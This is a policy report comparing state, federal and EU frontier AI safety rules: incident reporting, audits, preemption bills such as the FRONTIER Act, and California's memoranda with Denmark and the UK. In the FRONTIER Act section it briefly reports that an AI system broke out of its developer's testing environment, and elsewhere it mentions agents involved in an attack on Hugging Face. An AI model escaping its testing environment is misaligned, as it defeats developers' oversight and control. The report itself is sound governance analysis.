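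*Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) explains that Illinois kept the annual independent audits that California and New York had dropped. The auditors also have legal duties and can face penalties for neglecting them. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill. The newsletter itbb, in *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, objects that the auditors check whether a company complies with its own safety framework but do not test its models. A company that left a known danger out of its framework could therefore pass the audit. This is a weakness, but an auditor could still catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, as critics accuse OpenAI of doing in California.

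Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026. Virginia and Connecticut had enacted schemes for independent verification organisations, but CSIS does not include them among the frontier safety laws it compares.

No formal body appears to coordinate these states. CSIS describes key lawmakers working together on their bills, often with advice from the same campaign groups. The Climate Alliance, despite its limits, has members, common targets and annual emissions figures, and foreign ministers can contact it directly. A minister wanting to discuss AI incidents with the American states would have to separately approach an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York, and Illinois.

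The states do not yet have an established way to share confidential reports, even with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that they use a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York's law is worded broadly enough that DIGIT could do this fairly easily. California might find it harder to reciprocate, because its law's list of permitted recipients mentions state agencies, a term that probably covers only California's own. If the platform worked, it would be the closest AI equivalent to the Climate Alliance, and a foreign government might one day ask to join.

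### California, New York and the European Union

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The act describes these duties broadly, and a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign sets out in detail how to meet them.

CSIS compared nine documents, including the Code, six state bills and a set of promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024. It found that all nine require a developer to have a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of its models and take steps to reduce them. The documents differ much more over which models and dangers they cover.

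| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Basic duties from 10^23 operations, safety duties from 10^25 or if the EU's AI Office designates a model |
| What is published | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus a state list of registered developers | A safety framework, which companies may summarise or redact |
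| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The European Commission, through its AI Office, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

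The CSIS report dates California's law from January 2027, a year too late, and wrongly treats the $500 million revenue test as a condition for being covered at all. Both states' laws also place some duties on smaller companies that train frontier models.

The computing thresholds greatly affect how many models each law covers. California and New York set theirs at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU's. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that in practice the state laws would cover only OpenAI and xAI. That is almost certainly too few, since Epoch's figures are estimates and Anthropic has already written a framework to comply with California's law. The EU's AI Office can also add a smaller model that it considers dangerous, while California and New York would have to change their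 statutes to do the same.

The deadlines are hard to compare because they apply to different events. The EU Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to someone's health, rights or property or to the environment. CSIS gives 15 days as the usual period in California, Illinois and Massachusetts, which is also the longest the EU allows. These figures do not support its claim that companies have longer to report in the EU than under most American bills.

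New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of the EU's but applies to far fewer incidents. If a chatbot gave a patient bad medical advice and the patient died, the EU would probably expect a report within ten days. New York would expect none, because nobody stole the model, lost control of it or came close to a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face is also closer to the EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches than to anything in the state definitions. But the EU might not have been entitled to a report on that attack. Its power depends mainly on what companies sell there, and Narayan notes that most of the agents were running an internal research model that OpenAI had never released.

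The EU's rules also cover risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation of the public and violations of fundamental rights. The state laws would do little to help a government that worries mostly about AI in its elections.

Penalties differ more than anything else in the table. *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* (Fine) gives the European maximum for most violations as 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, about a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

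### OpenAI's proposal to avoid duplicate rules

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) quotes the company's argument that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California".

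OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Code and had announced only the week before that it intended to sign it. Once it had to pay for compliance in Europe, it had an obvious interest in reusing that work elsewhere. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* described the letter chiefly as a way to persuade states to accept federal standards. That reading fits the federal half of the proposal but not the other half, under which an American state would have deferred to EU rules.

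California adopted little of it. Its law and New York's later one allow a federal rule on incident reporting to count as equivalent, but neither allows this for foreign rules. A voluntary agreement with CAISI would not qualify either, because the provisions cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance documents.

The proposal would have saved companies some paperwork and let California benefit from the EU's wider rules without hiring more staff. It might also have encouraged more developers to sign the Code, which EU officials would have welcomed. But OpenAI wanted California to accept the signature itself, and a company can sign a code and then break it. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in 2026 of releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised, the company could have answered that California should presume it compliant because it had signed the Code. Enforcement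 would have depended largely on officials in Brussels. California might also have stopped receiving incident reports, since companies send them to the European authorities under the Code.

OpenAI did not ask the EU to accept Californian compliance in return. Under mutual acceptance, the EU would give up more than California because its rules are stricter. It would lose its safety duties for models between the two computing thresholds, its rules on manipulation and rights, its shorter deadlines and nearly all of its power to fine. In exchange, it would get help from a regulator that is close to the companies but has no right to inspect their models. That would be a poor trade for the EU unless California also agreed to share what it learns.

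A narrower arrangement would suit New York and the EU better. Both could accept the same safety framework and risk summaries as filings, while each still decided whether the company had obeyed that jurisdiction's law. Companies could also send both governments any incident report that either one required. New York already does something similar with federal reports. DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to require copies of reports that companies file in Europe. The EU would have to make its own rule to receive copies of reports filed in New York.

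### What similar wording is worth

CSIS attributes the similarity between American and European rules to the people who worked on them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047, then chaired the group that wrote the EU Code's measures on technical risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice chair of the Code's transparency group and helped write the expert report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies also lobbied each government. The governments therefore adopted similar rules without making any commitments to each other.

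By that standard, California has cooperated more closely with Quebec on carbon than with New York on AI. California and Quebec set different targets and covered different gases, but companies in either place could use permits issued by the other. California and New York have almost the same AI law, but neither has to tell the other when a developer reports an incident.

Common definitions have some value. A foreign official can compare companies' frameworks without learning a new vocabulary for each state, and governments that later decide to exchange reports will at least agree on what an incident is. Phillips-Robins and Singer also say the similarity spares developers the confusion of conflicting state rules.

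The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) disagrees, arguing that "alignment is not the same as unity" and that companies will have to file almost the same material twice. It is right about the filing, since a large developer will owe quarterly summaries to both states and may have to report one incident on two different schedules. But a second copy is a minor expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The greater waste is that two offices will receive the same report and may never discuss it.

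New York and Illinois have based their laws on the same model as California's, including its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack fell outside that definition, so the three states together may give a foreign government no more warning than California alone. DIGIT could interpret the definition more broadly, or use its power to write regulations to ask for reports of less serious events. A foreign government that wants those reports would do well to approach DIGIT now, before the office settles its rules and practices.

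## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Cal OES and DIGIT receive incident reports only because state statutes require developers to send them, and Congress could override both statutes with one of its own. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws since 2025 but have not yet passed a statute that does. Their first proposal would have banned state rules and put almost nothing in their place, while the leading House bill in late 2026 would regulate frontier developers more heavily than California does.

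### The moratorium and the defence bill

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the moratorium would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, and replaced the rest with "essentially nothing". Had it become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which its legislature was still debating that summer, until 2035.

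House Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Trump promoted the idea on social media a day after the first reports, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). A letter to congressional leaders from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed any such moratorium. At a hearing on AI chatbots, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, called the policy "regressive, unconstitutional, and widely condemned", as Common Dreams reported. The attempt failed, and seven months later Trahan co-authored a preemption bill.

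### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with AI laws deemed "onerous" also lose access to some of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The money at risk is the part not used to build networks.

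The order binds federal officials but not states. California does not have to change SB 53 just because the president considers it onerous. The task force can ask a judge to strike a law down, but it needs a legal argument that would have worked without the order. Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right about the order's direct effect, but a state may still give up a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant.

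No federal statute regulates frontier AI, so the task force would probably have to rely on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from it that, even where Congress has passed no law, states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. SB 53 puts the same duties on a developer in Texas as on one in San Francisco, so discrimination would be hard to show. The burden argument is stronger, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and California's rules affect all its customers. But in National Pork Producers v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

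The funding threat is likely to matter most to states with small budgets and many homes without fast internet. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes another tactic, direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. That pressure might stop those states from joining California and New York, but it gives the White House little influence over Gavin Newsom or Kathy Hochul.

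### The March framework and the FTC's statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework, a list of recommendations with no legal force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thought it did more to promote dangerous AI systems than to protect anyone from them.

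Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, has proposed one version of a federal AI standard. According to a summary from her office, it would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. It would preempt state rules on the same subject.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC argues that federal regulation impliedly preempts state measures such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Under implied preemption, a state law gives way even though Congress never said it should, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress wanted.

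A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law but does not bind states or courts, and this one was only a proposal. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The preemption theory would fit SB 53 poorly even if a court accepted it, because a company can publish a safety framework without deceiving its customers.

### Colorado changes its law

Colorado is the one state where federal litigation preceded a change in the law. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with algorithmic bias, such as an automated system that treats some job applicants unfairly. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mostly on notices. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

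The suits may have hastened the change, but they were not the only reason for it. The act was controversial in Colorado, and the legislature had amended it before. Because the state changed the law before a court ruled on whether the original was constitutional, neither the federal government nor California can cite Colorado as a precedent in a dispute over California's laws.

For a foreign government, Colorado's repeal of its own rules is more worrying than federal preemption. Congress would usually debate preemption publicly for months, and a court case can take years, but a state legislature that backs down can repeal its own law much faster. California and New York currently seem less likely to do this. Both states' attorneys general are stepping up AI enforcement, and even OpenAI wants SB 53 to be stricter.

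### Has anyone challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

Broadband Breakfast's two accounts of the preemption fight, both published on 29 November 2026, mention no lawsuit against either law. They cover the Colorado suits and every main federal move since December 2025. They might have left out a smaller case, but they probably would have included a Justice Department suit against California's best-known AI law.

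The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, which may explain why no one has challenged it in court. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but it has led to no recorded penalty, and the companies with the most to lose have mostly accepted it. xAI has shown that it will sue a state, but Bullock points out that it complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, which is surely cheaper than a lawsuit. The first serious challenge might not come until California tries to fine a company, which could then argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional.

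### The Great American AI Act

The most important proposal was the Great American AI Act. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, published it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that she decided to act because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking into computer systems.

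The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last three years, a limit that Trahan's office said would force Congress to return to the subject.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law by replacing them with similar national rules, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would also preempt part of California's law on watermarking AI-generated media and the state's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. States could still regulate what happens after a company deploys a model, and would keep their general laws on matters such as civil rights, privacy and product liability.

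Bullock doubts that a court would have kept to this list. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice instead of how the state describes it. He cites National Meat Association v. Harris, which involved a federal statute that barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had restricted the sale of certain pork, and the Supreme Court held that this restriction in effect regulated slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state law forbidding companies to offer a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by changing how it trained the chatbot.

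On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden the business-friendly law Colorado had passed weeks earlier and parts of a Texas law on AI and child abuse material. California's two pork cases also show how much an act of Congress would matter. The state lost in Harris, where a federal statute barred its rule, but won in Ross, where no federal statute did.

The draft had little support. *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (Roll Call, 2026) found House Democrats split between compromising with Republicans and seeking much more sweeping rules. On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress to demand that it remove the preemption, according to *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (Axios, 2026). Such an even balance between the parties is unusual on any AI question, and it suggests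 that many state Republicans do not share the White House's view of states' powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Trahan, Obernolte and two more members from each party introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which kept the draft's rules on catastrophic risk but dropped most of its other subjects. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

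The bill starts from the same computing threshold as SB 53 and copies much of its approach, but it goes further. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed organisation to judge, continually, whether their safeguards were good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no state official has a comparable power. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals, and a company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

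The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The bill has no such condition, and it would also cover any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES considered below California's threshold.

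#### What section 9(b) would bar

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of laws the clause targets.

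The bill does not define "new". California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and that the clause prevents only later additions. But the clause also bars states from enforcing such rules, which would make little sense if existing laws were exempt, and the summary from one of the bill's authors contradicts California's reading. A court would most likely find that the bill displaces the main parts of SB 53. Congress could settle the question by adding a few words to the bill.

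The ban on state rules is wider than the federal rules that would replace them. Federal duties would apply only above 10^26 computing operations, while section 9 would protect anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size from state rules. A state could not require a smaller developer to report a near-catastrophe, and the federal act would not require it either. The Commerce Department could widen this gap by raising the threshold through regulation, but it could not lower the threshold.

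Section 9 contains no delay, so states would presumably lose their powers when the act became law. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and California might be unable to enforce its own requirement in the meantime. Section 9 covers fewer subjects than the June draft but, unlike that draft, has no expiry date, so its preemption would last until Congress changed the law.

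The definition of incident reporting includes reports to any state, agency, regulator "or other governmental entity", which appears to cover foreign governments. California could therefore no longer require developers to warn Denmark directly about an incident in Danish hospitals. It could still authorise Cal OES to share the reports it already has, since that would impose no duty on developers, but the office would soon have few new ones.

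#### What the savings clauses keep

States would keep general laws that do not target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on such laws and could probably continue. States could also regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as this did not indirectly impose duties on developers. They could pass laws to protect children and set rules for the AI systems their agencies buy.

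California could use the exception for state purchasing to make incident reporting a condition of its contracts with AI companies. This would be better than nothing, but a poor replacement for SB 53, because courts might object if the state used its contracts to regulate everything else a supplier did.

The three barred areas do not include whistleblower protection, so SB 53's rules on it would probably survive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the federal rules, so the state rules would be needed.

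State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal incident reports, and could sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 has no daily multiplier. A foreign government that had been talking to Cal OES might then have to talk to the attorney general's office instead. Trahan's summary does not mention whether an attorney general could send a report abroad.

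### Trahan's proposal for a floor

On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would make the federal rules a minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more, but the federal rules would override weaker ones. Companies in states without any such law would have to meet the federal standard.

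In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised the full text later. It had not appeared by the end of the month, so the last column of the table is based on a summary.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Floor, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports under SB 53 and RAISE | Displaced for three years | Displaced, with no end date | Remain where they are more protective |
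| Incident reports to Cal OES and DIGIT | Displaced, but attorneys general may receive federal reports | The same, with no end date | Remain where they are more protective |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Unclear | Probably remain | Probably remain |
| DIGIT's power to add reporting rules | Suspended for three years | Mostly lost | Remains for stricter rules |
| New and stricter state laws on frontier safety | Barred for three years | Barred in the three areas | Allowed |
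| General consumer and nuisance laws | Remain | Remain | Probably remain |

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective, which can be difficult. New York requires a report within 72 hours, but only for a narrow set of incidents. A federal act might give companies longer but cover many more incidents. If a court then compared the laws as a whole, it might well find New York's weaker and treat it as preempted. If it compared them provision by provision, New York could keep its deadline for the incidents on its own list. The second method would be much better for foreign governments, because they would benefit from both the broader federal definition and New York's shorter deadline.

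A floor would also give Obernolte much less than he negotiated for in June. He has wanted for years to spare companies from differing state rules, and a floor would leave stricter state rules in place. His support for the July bill does not mean he will support this one.

### The case for one national standard

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, so it is better treated as a statement of the industry's hopes than as a measurement.

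CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. A small company that sells hiring software in thirty states may well struggle to keep track of these laws. But very few of them concern frontier safety, and the three states that have enacted a frontier safety law used much the same text. The cost of complying with laws on hiring, chatbots and watermarks is therefore a poor guide to the cost of complying with SB 53.

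A stronger argument for overriding state laws is that if a company trains one model for the entire country, the strictest state effectively makes the rules for everyone, and people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislature. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to prevent this kind of problem. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said he wanted uniform safety standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

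Bullock makes the best safety case for federal rules. State agencies have few experts and little experience regulating complicated technology, while the Commerce Department can write detailed rules and enforce them nationally. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and remove the bad ones. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing body, which had been receiving $15 million.

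He adds that the federal government intervenes even without a federal AI statute. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model, although it had no procedure designed for the purpose. If Washington is going to intervene anyway, a law would at least help companies and foreign governments know what to expect.

### The case for stronger state laws

States had frontier rules in force before Congress agreed on any, and the federal drafts borrowed heavily from them. Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions repeat SB 53 almost word for word. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also changed some features, including the definition of a critical safety incident. Congress could make such corrections because California had already tried the original provisions, and a long freeze on state laws would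 end such experiments.

The state legislators who wrote to Congress in June feared that preemption would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly. Bullock shares this concern, though he wants a federal law. He considered the June draft harmful on balance because Congress has such difficulty passing AI laws that the country might be stuck with the rules of 2026. More capable models may need stricter rules, and states have so far responded faster than Congress. He would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk if they displaced only state rules on the same risk. The July bill came close to that, apart from its wider protection for small developers.

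If there is only one regulator, its failures can also affect the whole country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety, and under the FRONTIER Act he would decide whether to suspend a dangerous model. Both versions of the Obernolte–Trahan plan partly address this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, but the attorneys general could not write new rules if Commerce's were weak.

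On balance, the arguments for a federal standard are good, but Congress can address them without banning stricter state laws. A federal minimum would give the country national rules and let states keep improving on them. The main cost would fall on a handful of very large companies, which would have to follow several similar laws but can afford to do so.

A foreign government would gain from a federal regulator with wider powers and better information than Cal OES has, but only if that regulator were willing to share what it learned. The June draft would have directed federal agencies to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments for AI research and technical standards, but the FRONTIER Act contains no such provision. The Act would therefore strengthen American oversight while letting an administration that rejects global governance of AI decide whether to warn other countries.

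### What the November elections changed

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this to leave the mix of state laws in place for now, but thinks it could also lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action as of September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office on 3 January. Axios wrote in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI plan instead of Trahan's compromise with Obernolte. Her switch to a floor looks like an attempt to save her bill by making it acceptable to her party.

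Neither side can easily get what it wants. Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of 100 Senate votes. A bill that simply abolished state AI laws would have almost no chance in a Democratic Congress, and Trump, who has spent two years attacking state rules, would need to sign any bill that set a federal minimum standard.

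A compromise is still possible because more people in both parties now want federal controls. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Some Democrats might accept losing state laws if they thought the federal powers were strong enough, especially after another serious incident.

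The elections did not affect the task force, the funding threat or the FTC's proposal, since all three belong to the executive branch. If Congress remains deadlocked, the administration may rely on them more. It could also sign an international agreement that displaces a conflicting state law on foreign affairs grounds.

### How long state laws are likely to last

A foreign government can reasonably expect SB 53 and the RAISE Act to remain in force through 2027, and probably until Trump leaves office. The executive actions cannot repeal them, the constitutional arguments against them look weak, and the new Congress is unlikely to repeal them without replacing them. This is a forecast about American politics, however, and could easily be wrong.

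If state AI laws end, it will most likely be through a bargain that moves their contents into federal law. Developers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents, perhaps under stricter rules, but the reports would go first to the Commerce Department. This would hardly affect a foreign government that only reads published documents, but one that had arranged to receive confidential warnings from a state office could lose them on the day the president signed the bill.

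Congress might override state AI laws with little notice. A separate AI bill would take months to pass, but leaders can add a few paragraphs to a defence or budget bill in its last weeks. Foreign officials who work with a state should therefore agree in advance on what happens to information already exchanged, much as California continued to honour Ontario's carbon allowances after the province left their joint carbon market. They should also get to know the state's attorney general. Under both the June draft and the July bill, that office could still receive incident reports after Cal OES and DIGIT had lost the power to demand them.

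## California's memoranda with Denmark and the United Kingdom

California signed a memorandum of understanding with Denmark in August 2025 and another with the United Kingdom in February 2026. Both mention AI but deal mostly with climate and energy, and neither gives the foreign government a right to learn anything about an AI model. They still help show how far a governor can go in making agreements with another country on his own authority, and how the federal government reacts when he does.

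### What California agreed with Denmark

The Governments of Denmark and California's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) mentions AI once, in the opening statements that explain why the two governments want to cooperate. They say there that both prioritize new technologies, "including artificial intelligence", and see the need for a safe and trustworthy digital future. The list of areas for cooperation includes "emerging technologies" twice but does not mention AI. Cybersecurity is more prominent than AI in the memorandum. The objectives include stronger digital and cyber resilience, and the possible activities include talks on cybersecurity practices and on how to govern technology.

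Officials said work under California's agreement with Denmark would largely focus on green energy, sustainability and AI, according to KQED's *California and Denmark Sign ‘Comprehensive’ Agreement on Climate and Tech* (2025). Lars Løkke Rasmussen, the Danish foreign minister, called the agreement the most comprehensive Denmark had made with any American state, but his example of joint work was a project with Stanford University to map underground water.

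Denmark's consulate in Silicon Valley and the California Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development are supposed to write an action plan and meet at least once a year. The Danes know the area well, having opened an innovation centre there in 2006, but their Californian counterpart handles business and investment and has no role in enforcing SB 53. The memorandum mentions neither Cal OES, which receives reports of AI incidents, nor the attorney general. The two sides may choose contacts from any relevant authority, so they could add someone from Cal OES. Until they do, a Danish diplomat with a question about an AI incident could expect little more than an introduction.

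The memorandum with Denmark creates no legal duties and no budget. Each side pays its own costs, and any joint project depends on money that the two governments have yet to find. The agreement lasts until August 2030, five years in all, but either side can end it at any time and only has to try to give 60 days' notice. The promises don't depend on each other, so Denmark could stop taking part without releasing California from its own. This probably has a constitutional purpose, since courts treat reciprocal obligations as one sign of a compact that needs Congress's consent.

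Denmark has more than 30 such memoranda with American partners at federal, state and city level, according to State of Green's *Denmark and California enter strategic agreement on green innovation*. Its agreement with California adds to its federal contacts rather than replacing them.

### The British memorandum and how it could cover AI

The UK Government's *UK–California memorandum of understanding* (2026) is a climate agreement whose subjects include offshore wind, hydrogen, carbon markets, methane, electric vehicles and farming. It mentions AI twice, both times next to nuclear fusion in a list of technologies that deserve research. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and the California Environmental Protection Agency run it, and neither tests AI models. Governor Newsom and Ed Miliband, the British energy secretary, discussed AI's implications for energy on the day they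 signed it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Trump lashes out at California governor’s green energy deal with UK*.

The British memorandum's legal terms are almost the same as Denmark's, except that the notice period is 30 days instead of 60. The two governments may use any form of cooperation they both accept, as long as it serves the memorandum's objectives, which include responsible innovation in emerging technologies. They can also amend the text in writing at any time. Britain and California could therefore add AI without starting a new negotiation.

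If California and the United Kingdom named Cal OES and the UK AI Security Institute as contacts under their memorandum, British testers could teach Cal OES how to judge a company's short description of an incident. The two agencies could rehearse their response to a model that had broken into computers in both places. They could also compare the safety frameworks that companies publish and agree on a common form for describing incidents. None of this would require confidential reports or a transfer of money. British experts could work in Sacramento temporarily, but the memorandum keeps each side's staff under the direction of their own employer.

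Even an amended memorandum could not give the British institute the confidential incident reports that developers file under SB 53, because both sides have to comply with existing law. Britain might have a better chance of getting such reports from New York, whose law is worded more broadly.

Non-binding agreements can produce results when the state has expertise to share, as California's air regulator did when it advised Australia on vehicle emissions. Cal OES has far less experience with AI, so Britain would probably do the teaching for the first few years. Its early benefit would be a better-informed regulator close to the companies.

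National governments sign agreements devoted to AI safety, as Australia and the United Kingdom did on 25 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Australia and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding*, 2026). No US state is known to have signed anything similar with a foreign AI regulator or testing institute. Such an agreement could exist unnoticed, because states do not have to report their agreements to Congress.

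### Trump's objection and the British reply

Trump attacked the British agreement within hours. He told Politico it was "inappropriate" for Newsom to make such agreements and "inappropriate for them to be dealing with him" (Cai, *Trump derides Newsom and calls his UK deal 'inappropriate'*, 2026). He also called Newsom a loser and his environmental work a disaster. Some of this was surely personal, since Newsom has talked publicly about running for president in 2028 (BreakingNews.ie, *Trump slams energy deal between California and Britain, Politico reports*).

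The British government disagreed with Trump while trying not to escalate the dispute. Miliband said two days later that he and his colleagues "were elected to stand up for the British national interest", and that Britain would work with anyone to advance it (Energy Connects' *Miliband Stands by Newsom Climate Deal After Trump Backlash* (2026)). A government spokesman was more conciliatory, calling the relationship with the United States a cornerstone of British security and prosperity and pointing to a nuclear partnership the two countries had signed the year before (Chapman's *Donald Trump issues fierce warning to UK as Ed Miliband signs deal* (2026)).

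Miliband's department gave the best answer to criticism of the agreement by describing it as one of a series with US states, "including Florida and Texas", according to Fine Day Radio's *Trump slams energy deal between California and Britain, Politico reports*. Both states have Republican governors, which makes it hard to object to such agreements in general. The UK Government's *UK and California deepen ties on clean energy to boost investment* reports economic memoranda with 11 other states.

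There is no sign that Trump punished Britain for the memorandum. The Ukrainian news agency UNN claimed in *Trump called Governor Newsom's deal with Great Britain an inappropriate interference* that the administration had told the Justice Department to check whether it was legal. The claim deserves little weight because the Reuters and Bloomberg reports on the dispute do not mention it.

Trump did threaten trade with Britain that April, but for other reasons. A deal between the two countries had capped most additional American tariffs on British goods at 10%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations*. Trump was angry that Britain opposed military action against Iran, and said the deal could "always be changed" (Cai's *Trump threatens to shred UK trade deal over Starmer’s Iran war stance* (2026)). About a week later he threatened "a big tariff" unless Britain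 dropped its 2% tax on the revenues of large American technology companies (Alliance News' *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax* (2026)).

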